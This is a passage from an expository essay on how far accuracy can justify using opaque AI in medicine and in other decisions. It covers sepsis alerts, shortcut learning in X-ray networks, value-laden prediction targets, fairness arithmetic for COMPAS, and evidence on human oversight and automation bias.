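The new version did better than the old one at every site. Its AUROC was close to or above what Epic reported, so a developer's figures can hold up. However, a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites, so no hospital could safely use another's threshold. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before their blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

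Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers judge the model once per patient, typically by the highest score of the stay, or judge every score separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the new version by the first method and 0.62 by the second. The second figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to act on the latest score.

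### A network that recognised the hospital

A system can also do well in tests by *shortcut learning*, relying on a feature that happens to track the right answer in the data but isn't what the developers wanted it to detect. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a clear example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

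The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A program that ignored the patients' lungs and rated every Mount Sinai image as riskier would therefore do surprisingly well. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from the NIH. If we pick one image from each group at random, the program ranks them correctly when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH:

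0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73

In about another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same place. These ties count as half right, which brings the AUROC to roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a program, and it scored 0.861.

A network could easily have learned this trick, because a second network that they trained to name the source of an image was right more than 99.9% of the time. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, they put together new training sets in which they controlled the rates. When one hospital had far more pneumonia than the other, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. When the rates were equal, its performance in Indiana was consistent with its performance at home. (The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval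 from 0.745 to 0.885.)

Newer systems also rely on shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on medical questions that came with images. The models often chose the right answer even when the researchers removed the image, and sometimes gave a different answer after trivial changes to the wording. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

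### Better systems and harder tests

MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents work together like a panel of doctors, has taken a more realistic test. It starts with a short description of a patient and must ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced this test, and *Science* published a larger study in October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

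These are large differences, though the test conditions account for part of the gap on the hard cases. Park Jeong-min (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that physicians without reference materials scored 22%, so letting them look things up added 14 points. The study did not include the specialists or teams who would normally handle such cases, and its patients were simulated. A real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand a question, and a laboratory may lose a sample. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

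Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the language model it runs on, and that it did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If Microsoft switches to another model, someone will have to check whether the 83% still applies.

In a study that *Science* published in April 2026, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess came closer to ordinary practice by giving an OpenAI model the records of 76 real emergency patients. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model matched and often outperformed doctors, and in one case it correctly suspected that lupus explained a patient's illness. But doctors had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not help or harm them. The model also relied on the staff's choices about what to ask and measure.

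An average score can also hide how often a system fails on questions it usually gets right. If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions, users could learn to avoid them. But the models in *The Illusion of Readiness* sometimes changed their answers when only the wording changed, so at least some of their mistakes were harder to predict.

Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each question right and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it is right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. A doctor who asks it once about a drug dose still has a 97% chance of a right answer, but she can't conclude from four right answers that the fifth will be right.

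### When patients ask the questions

Most tests of medical chatbots leave out the people who will use them. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the descriptions directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases. They did no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

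Users often left out details that the model needed. Even when the model mentioned the right condition, they often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a higher score on a medical exam would not be evidence of that, since the older models already did well when tested without users.

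Staff trained to use a language model can benefit more from it. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. The clinics had coached their staff to respond to the warnings. Patients' reports of how they were doing afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups, so it is uncertain how much the reduction in errors helped them.

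Like MASAI, this study measured software and its users together in routine care. We shouldn't assume that systems that haven't been studied this way would do as well.

### Would explanations have revealed the failures sooner?

Ratti and Zuchowski write that people usually detect an opaque system's shortcuts only after it starts to misclassify images. This suggests that opacity delays the discovery of faults, but the cases above only partly support this.

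Epic's first model was a logistic regression, the kind of model that Rudin recommends because people can read it, but hospitals couldn't read this one because Epic kept it secret. If Epic had published the model, a doctor could have seen that it used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor performance. A description of how Epic defined sepsis would have been an even clearer warning. Neither fact explains an individual score. The second version combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow, yet it predicts sepsis better.

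Researchers discovered the pneumonia network's problem by testing it at another hospital, and changing the training data helped them find the cause. Neither step required them to explain how the network reached a particular answer.

The best evidence that explanations are useful comes from DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They copied the design of several published networks, which had been trained on COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites and on images of patients without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. On X-rays from Spain, their networks lost half their predictive performance. Saliency maps then showed that the networks often responded to the edges of the image and to the markers that radiographers use to show left and right. When the researchers swapped markers between images to confirm this,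 a marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the network's score for the disease.

Here, too, testing revealed the failure and the explanations helped find its cause. But DeGrave and colleagues also point out that some shortcuts work at every hospital, so testing at a new one won't expose them. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that relies on the tube will seem accurate wherever doctors use drains, but it will be useless for undiagnosed patients, who are the ones who need it.

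Researchers can also catch this by comparing test results for patients with and without a drain, but they have to think of drains first. An explanation might suggest the idea. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers had an AI agent look through the features inside such a network and pick out any that were not evidence of a collapsed lung, without telling it to look for tubes. The features an agent picks out still need testing, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends changing the suspicious feature while keeping the medical content the same, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

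People can also look for shortcuts without explaining any diagnostic system. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to tell COVID-19 images from others by a single irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. The networks succeeded on one public collection of X-rays, which means its images contained those shortcuts. The researchers found none in three collections that medical professionals had put together. This method can be used before anyone builds a diagnostic network, but it finds only the shortcuts that somebody thought to check for.

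Explanations therefore seem most useful to developers, who can use them to decide what to test next. DeGrave and colleagues go further and want explainable AI to be a prerequisite for using machine learning in clinics. Their results support requiring developers to search for shortcuts, and explanation methods are one good way to do that, but the results don't show that a doctor needs an explanation of each output. A coloured patch over a tube might warn her that the network is relying on a shortcut, but she could miss it on a busy day, while a developer can fix the network for everyone.

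### Monitoring after deployment

Hospitals need to keep measuring a system's accuracy while they use it, because no test before use can cover every later change. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists new laboratory equipment, different patients and changes in how staff record diagnoses among the reasons a system may get worse. It adds that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI they use. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI products came with plans for monitoring.

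A monitoring plan can be quite simple. In an example from *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, a hospital checks every three months how well a model's predicted risks match actual results and how well it ranks patients in different groups. The hospital revalidates the model if its AUROC falls below 0.72 or the disease's prevalence changes by more than 10%.

Such checks can detect a gradual decline or a group of patients for whom the system does badly, but only if the hospital later learns whether the system was right. With EchoNext, the hospital may never hear of the cases the system missed, because patients with low scores usually don't get an echocardiogram. The hospital could give echocardiograms to a random sample of these patients. If it scanned 200 and found disease in four, it could estimate that about 2% of patients with low scores have disease.

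Monitoring is harder when a system's warnings help doctors prevent the outcome that it predicts. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show that the better the doctors succeed, the worse the system appears to be. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and the system flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags:

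| Deterioration prevented among flagged patients | Flagged patients who still deteriorate | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 80% | 53% |
| Half | 40 | 67% | 27% |
| Three quarters | 20 | 50% | 13% |

The system is equally good in all three rows. A hospital that looked only at the last two columns might abandon it just when it was saving the most patients.

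The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert from Epic's model might lead doctors to order both, which would make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers think this effect was probably small, because recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version arrived.

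A hospital could avoid both problems by hiding the scores of some randomly chosen patients and seeing what happens to them. That becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on the system, since those patients may get worse care. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many patients the alerts saved and correcting the figures:

true positive predictive value = apparent value + (share of all patients saved / share of all patients flagged)

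In the second row, alerts saved 40 of the 1,000 patients (4%) and the system flagged 15%. The correction adds 4/15, or about 27 percentage points, which restores the original 53%. The method worked well in simulations. But nobody can observe how many patients the alerts saved, so the hospital has to estimate that number from how well the treatment works and how many more patients now receive it.

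## What accuracy means when the prediction depends on values

Hospitals may struggle to estimate how many patients an alert has saved, but everyone agrees that the aim is to save them. In other uses of AI, people disagree about what a right answer would be. Buijsman compares the argument from accuracy to what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, the idea that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial. No court convicts all the guilty and frees all the innocent, but a good one comes close. We can judge how close a court comes because whether a defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on what the jury decides.

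An accuracy figure depends on a standard for which outputs count as correct. When a system ranks patients for extra care or applicants for a job, somebody has to choose that standard, and the choice can depend on values that no test of the system can check.

### Choosing what to predict

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and hospitals and insurers use software to allocate the limited places. One widely used algorithm scored patients by how much their care was likely to cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them even when they were sick. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

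A better forecast of costs would not have solved this. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One will cost 12,000 dollars next year, while the other, who lives far from a clinic and misses appointments, will cost 5,000. A perfect forecast would rank the second patient far below the first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers had a practical reason to predict costs, because health systems collect much of their data for billing and costs are easy to find in their records.

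*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the *construct*, which is what developers want to know, from the *target variable*, which is what they train the system to predict. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but its data show arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. An employer who wants good salespeople may train a system to predict sales, and end up hiring people who sell a lot but are rude to customers. In both cases, accuracy measures only how well the system predicts the target variable.

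Even a perfect measure of illness would leave the hospital with a choice. Liu and colleagues distinguish between helping the people who would do worst without help and helping those for whom it would make the most difference. Suppose one place is left in the programme:

| | Risk of emergency admission without help | Risk with help | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
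| Ben | 20% | 8% | 12 points |

A hospital that puts the neediest first will choose Anna, and one that wants to prevent as many admissions as possible will choose Ben. The two hospitals could disagree even if every figure in the table were exactly right. Liu and colleagues think either aim can be reasonable, but note that organisations may follow one without having discussed it.

### Which mistakes are worse

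Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Suppose a hospital tests two systems on the same 1,000 patients:

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients missed | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 100 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 92% |
| Total harm if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm | 200 | 320 |

System B is more accurate, but system A does less harm if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm (20 × 5 + 100 = 200, against 60 × 5 + 20 = 320). They do equal harm if a miss is exactly twice as bad, and A is better whenever the ratio is higher. The hospital can use the test to estimate how many mistakes of each kind to expect, but not to decide how much worse one kind is than the other.

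The same comparison determines when a doctor should treat a particular patient. Let *p* be the chance that she is ill, M the harm of leaving an ill patient untreated, and F the harm of treating a healthy one. If we assume that the right decision does no harm, the expected harm is *p* × M without treatment and (1 − *p*) × F with it. Treatment is therefore better when

*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F, which means *p* > F / (F + M)

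If failing to treat someone who needs it is as bad as treating someone who doesn't, the doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 50%. If failing to treat is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 17%. A patient with a 30% risk should therefore go untreated in the first case and be treated in the second, even though the prediction is the same. A system that gives her doctor only "treat" or "do not treat" builds in a judgment about how bad each mistake is, instead of leaving that judgment to her.

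The bank that refused Maria set its 10% limit in the same way, but it weighed money instead of harm. A bank can look up what each mistake costs it, but a court has no such figures for a needless month in jail or a preventable assault. For most of the systems they discuss, Wang and colleagues find no consensus on how to weigh the two kinds of error. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear how the thresholds were chosen in a widely circulated guide to using the Public Safety Assessment, which scores American defendants before trial.

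The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised a similar worry in 2019 about systems that rank treatments, such as Watson for Oncology. Any such ranking depends on how much weight a longer life gets against side effects. If the designers fix that weighting and nobody can see it, McDougall argued, medicine may move back towards a time when doctors decided what was good for their patients.

Suppose one drug gives a patient 24 months to live, 10 of them with severe side effects, and another gives her 18 months with hardly any side effects. If she values a month with severe side effects at a fraction *w* of a good month, the first drug is worth 14 + 10*w* good months and the second is worth 18, so the first is better for her only if *w* is above 0.4. A system that ranks drugs by survival time effectively sets *w* at 1. If her *w* is 0.2, the system recommends the wrong drug, even if it predicts both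 drugs' effects perfectly.

The ranking is only advice, so her doctor can ignore it. But he needs to know that the system ranked the drugs by survival, and he may not be able to find that out if the system learned from specialists' past choices. McDougall accepted the use of such systems but proposed making them "value-flexible", so that they take account of each patient's priorities.

### When a prediction makes itself come true

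A medical prediction can affect what happens to the patient. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model from past records. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the treatment was helping these patients and not the ones who still receive it.

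Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and the model predicts that those with slow-growing tumours will survive for six months and the others will not:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

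Twenty more people die within six months, which makes the model look more accurate because their deaths match its predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, the model's accuracy on past patients doesn't guarantee that using it will help future ones. The situation is medically realistic, since doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid treating patients with poor prospects aggressively when they expect it to be futile.

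Harmful decisions make a model look better here, whereas successful treatment made a good system look worse in the earlier example of hospital alerts. A hospital therefore can't tell from a rising or falling AUROC whether its patients have benefited.

It might learn more from the model's *calibration*, or how closely predicted risks match actual results. Before the change, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived, so a well-calibrated model would give them a 40% chance. Afterwards only 20% survive, and the gap is a warning. But engineers might mistake the gap for ordinary drift and retrain the model on the new records. It would then predict 20%, and the warning would disappear.

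Good calibration both before and after doctors start using a model can even be a bad sign. In the same simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that it means the model's use has not changed any group's outcomes. They recommend a *cluster randomised trial*, in which researchers give the model to randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This is close to the prospective trial that London requires, and it would reveal the mistake about radiotherapy.

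Outside medicine, too, acting on a prediction can change the outcome being predicted. Wang and colleagues report that setting higher bail because of a defendant's predicted risk can make him more likely to reoffend. Charging risky borrowers higher interest makes their loans harder to repay. If Maria's bank had offered her a loan at a high interest rate and she had defaulted, its records would show a correct prediction, even if she would have repaid at the normal rate.

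### Outputs with no fact to match

Anyone can check whether a patient survived, whatever the cause. In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2020) argues that there is no such fact to check for some AI outputs. He gives the example of software that labels images. It might label a picture "man with a black bag", which is a description. It might also label the man "suspicious", which philosophers call a *thick* evaluative term because it both describes and judges, or "bad", a *thin* term that only judges.

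In *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins (2025) concludes that people should not delegate evaluations to machines, partly because nobody can establish how well a machine evaluates. We also judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot provide.

The label "suitable candidate" illustrates both points. If a company trains a network on its past hiring decisions, 90% accuracy means the network's predictions match the recruiters' decisions nine times out of ten, including decisions that were prejudiced. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had shown bias against women. When two recruiters disagree about an applicant, they can ask each other for reasons, but they can't get reasons from an opaque network. There is also no test that can settle a disagreement with the network, as an echocardiogram can with EchoNext. Opacity therefore matters more for this kind of output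 than for a diagnosis.

The company could instead predict something it can check. HireVue, which sells hiring software, trains its models on measures such as sales, client ratings or whether an employee stays for a year. Wang and colleagues cite AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.81 for these models. Even if these predictions are accurate, someone still has to decide whether a person who stays for a year is a good employee, and clients may give biased ratings.

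Robbins would let a machine report that someone is "solitary" and "loitering", but leave a human to decide whether that person is suspicious and to be answerable for the judgement. This is a sensible division, although describing and judging are harder to separate than they look. "Loitering" already suggests that the person has no good reason to be there, which a camera can't detect. Robbins's rule would allow most diagnostic systems, since "leaking valve" is a description, but it would exclude a system that judged which patients deserved treatment.

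### The dispute over COMPAS

Whether a system treats people fairly is also a value judgment, and researchers have tried to measure it. In 2016 ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of defendants in Florida. Among those with no later arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

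Both findings can be true of the same tool. Suppose the police rearrest half the people in one group and a fifth of those in another:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
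| Share of people not rearrested who were flagged | 40% | 10% |

A flag means the same in both groups, and the tool catches 60% of the people who are later rearrested in each. Yet a person who stays out of trouble is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. This follows from the arithmetic:

false positive rate = sensitivity × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Here *p* is the share of the group that the police rearrest, and PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people whom they rearrest, which is 60% in both groups. If the groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives. Developers could equalise the false positive rates, but only by letting the PPV or the sensitivity differ between the groups.

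A judge may care most that a flag indicates the same risk for every defendant. A defendant who won't reoffend will care more about the risk of being wrongly flagged. Improving the tool may shrink the gap, but as long as it makes mistakes, people have to decide which inequality is more acceptable.

We also can't tell from the figures how much of the difference between 50% and 20% comes from crime and how much from policing. Wang and colleagues see fairness measures as ways of identifying injustice, and doubt that adjusting an algorithm to satisfy one will correct it. If defendants miss their court dates, for instance, a court might do more good by helping them attend than by scoring them more evenly.

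### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues combine several of these problems into a general argument against *predictive optimisation*, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS and the software that forecast patients' costs both fit this definition. EchoNext does not, because it looks for a disease that the patient already has.

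Wang and colleagues ask readers to imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of who will have an accident. A teenager's wealth and neighbourhood are good predictors, so families move to richer areas to improve their children's chances. Because accidents are rare, the developers trained the system on speeding violations instead, and it prevents fewer accidents than they promised. Teenagers who fail can appeal, but nobody can tell them why they failed. Wang and colleagues think most people would reject this scheme at once, and that we accept similar systems elsewhere only because we are used to them.

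Wang and colleagues tested the argument by going through 387 reports, articles and web pages, where they found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation. They studied eight of the most important, including tools for predicting child abuse, school dropout and loan defaults. They looked for seven flaws in each, among them badly chosen targets, poor predictions and no effective way to challenge a decision, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every tool. For one of the eight, a life insurance tool, all the evidence was partial or circumstantial. They blame such gaps on company secrecy and a lack of published research. They conclude that people should presume predictive optimisation systems illegitimate until the developers show otherwise.

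Jon Kleinberg and colleagues earlier defended using predictions with the example of an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains, so someone deciding whether to take it needs only a good forecast. They argued that many policy decisions are like this. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real problem in which a prediction was enough to identify the best intervention. For example, a student may be likely to leave school because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't keep her enrolled.

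This objection is strong when risk scores are used to decide who gets help or punishment, but weaker when they're used to decide who gets tested. An ultrasound scan doesn't change whether a valve leaks, so the umbrella is a fair comparison for EchoNext until the doctor has to choose a treatment.

The alternatives to prediction also depend on values. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or returning to simple eligibility rules. With a lottery, decision-makers no longer try to find the people who would benefit most. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that eligibility rules can favour whichever groups have organised to demand inclusion.

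### Setting the values openly

A defender of accuracy can reply that, since every method depends on values, people should choose those values openly and then measure how well a system serves them. A hospital could announce what its system predicts, how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm, and how it compares groups to judge fairness. Critics would find these choices easier to dispute than a doctor's unspoken preferences. Wang and colleagues accept that putting goals into a formal system can make discrimination easier to see. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers discuss questions about whether the task is legitimate and the data suit it, and keep a written record of their answers.

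None of this requires anyone to explain an individual output. The hospital can say that its network predicts emergency admissions and that the hospital offers help above a risk of 17%, without knowing why a particular patient scored 30%. An interpretable model wouldn't have avoided the problem with health costs either. Doctors could have read every curve in a simple additive model trained to predict spending, but it would still have ranked patients by spending.

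The reply works best when people can observe the outcome, those affected broadly accept how the hospital weighs the errors, and a trial has measured what happens when doctors act on the predictions. Screening for heart disease could meet all three conditions.

Accuracy can also justify acting on unexplained outputs when patients disagree about what matters, provided that the system keeps its forecasts separate from judgments about how much each outcome matters. If a network reports a well-calibrated 30% risk, one patient can choose treatment and another with the same risk can decline it because she is more afraid of the side effects. For cancer drugs, the system would have to forecast survival and side effects separately so that the patient could weigh them herself. A network trained to output only a ranking of drugs has already combined the two, and a doctor may have no way to separate them.

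The reply works less well for COMPAS. A court can openly choose a measure of fairness, but some defendants will do worse under that measure than under another, and the score's accuracy is no reason for them to accept the choice. The reply also can't provide a fact that settles who counts as a "suitable candidate", so the company can only replace the phrase with a narrower one and defend the replacement.

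Sometimes an open discussion leads people to reject the target. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by a score called Life Years from Transplant, which predicted how long each patient would live after the operation. Critics pointed out that patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would be more likely to get a transplant, so people with kidney disease would have less reason to protect their remaining kidney function. This objection was one reason the proposal failed, and a more accurate score would not have answered it.

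## Whether human supervisors catch the errors of a more accurate system

When people agree on what counts as a right answer, hospitals and regulators often rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and organisations usually provide it by letting a person make the final decision after seeing the output. This protects patients only if the person can tell which outputs are wrong, which is difficult for someone who is usually wrong more often than the system.

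### What an override has to achieve

An *override* is a professional's decision to act against the system's recommendation. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a system is right 90% of the time and a clinician 80%, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases, we should expect:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System right | 72 | 18 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 |

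They disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of them (18/26, or about 69%). If the clinician always defers to the system, 90 decisions are right. If she always follows her own judgement, 80 are. Each correct override adds one right decision and each mistaken override removes one:

final accuracy = 90% + correct overrides − mistaken overrides

She therefore improves on the system only if more than half of her overrides are correct. If she chose at random which disagreements to override, only 31% would be correct. She needs a way to spot when the system is probably wrong, such as knowing something that isn't in the patient's record. If she did this perfectly, 98 decisions would be right. She would never question the other two, because she makes the same mistakes as the system.

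Her task becomes harder as the system improves. If she stays at 80%:

| System's accuracy | Disagreements in 100 cases | Share in which she is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 32 | 50% |
| 90% | 26 | 31% |
| 95% | 23 | 17% |
| 99% | about 21 | 4% |

The assumption of independent errors also overstates how many of the system's errors she can catch, because some cases are hard for everyone. If she shares five of the 90% system's ten errors, she can catch at most five, and the system is right in 15 of their 20 disagreements.

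### People who keep their own answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, tested how well people choose between their own answer and a system's. They asked 200 people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave their own answer, saw the system's and could then change theirs. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

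Participants who saw only the system's answer kept their own answer about 70% of the time when they were wrong and the system was right, and 72% of the time when they were right and the system was wrong. They were hardly more likely to keep a correct answer than a wrong one. Their accuracy was 55.5% before they saw the advice and 53.9% afterwards.

The system in this experiment was right about 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right about exactly half. Following it every time would have made the participants slightly less accurate, although Buijsman presents this as a case of people ignoring a system that was much more accurate than they were. More worryingly, the participants could barely tell its good advice from its bad advice. If the clinician in the example treated disagreements as they did, she would make about 6 correct overrides and 13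 mistaken ones, lowering accuracy from the system's 90% to 83%.

These participants were lay people who did little better than chance at the task, and they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Other online experiments suggest that lay people also make too little use of information about a system's accuracy. Buijsman cites a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues in which participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

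### People who stop checking

Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake of trusting the system too much, known as automation bias. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better systems encourage this, because checking takes effort and people do it only when the system seems likely enough to be wrong.

Suppose a recruiter checks 60% of the recommendations from a system that is 75% accurate, but only 20% of those from a system that is 85% accurate. If she always finds the truth when she checks, she does better with the worse system:

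75% system: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 90%

85% system: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 88%

For simplicity, Dell'Acqua's model makes this assumption about checking, but the result depends on it. If the recruiter is right only 72% of the time when she checks, she reaches about 73% accuracy with the worse system and 82% with the better one.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to select job applicants who were good at mathematics. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so their scores supplied the right answers. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three systems, and told them how accurate their system was:

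| | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate system | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate system | 74.4% | 19 |
| Almost perfect system | 84.8% | 19 |

Buijsman, like many others, cites this experiment as evidence that recruiters did worse with the better system. But the difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a second measure, which accounted for the recruiters' confidence, those with the 75% system did better by a margin at the edge of statistical significance. There is much stronger evidence that this group spent more time on each application.

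Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the headline result would replicate. The instructions also differed in more than the stated accuracy. They said one system performed "very well" and the other "well", which may have affected how hard the recruiters worked. Collins thinks the company would have done best to remove the recruiters, who were only 74% accurate when using a system that was 85% accurate on its own. If they had stopped paying attention and accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 85%. Even recruiters with an almost perfect system rejected enough of its advice to be wrong 15% of the time.

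Professionals do sometimes follow bad advice. Buijsman describes an experiment with 758 management consultants, in which GPT-4 lacked some of the context for a business problem. Consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those who worked without it, and those given brief training in how to use it did even worse. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. These doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others, although both groups had completed a course on using AI.

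### Whether the pair beats the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed differences in standard deviations to compare experiments that used different measures. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

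The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the system, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

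If people's errors were independent of the system's, people who always chose correctly between their own answer and the system's would have been right about 95% of the time on birds and 88% on reviews. The participants came close on birds, where they knew enough to recognise the system's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system. If so, supervision works best when the supervisor is more accurate than the system, but that is also when a hospital has the least reason to use the system.

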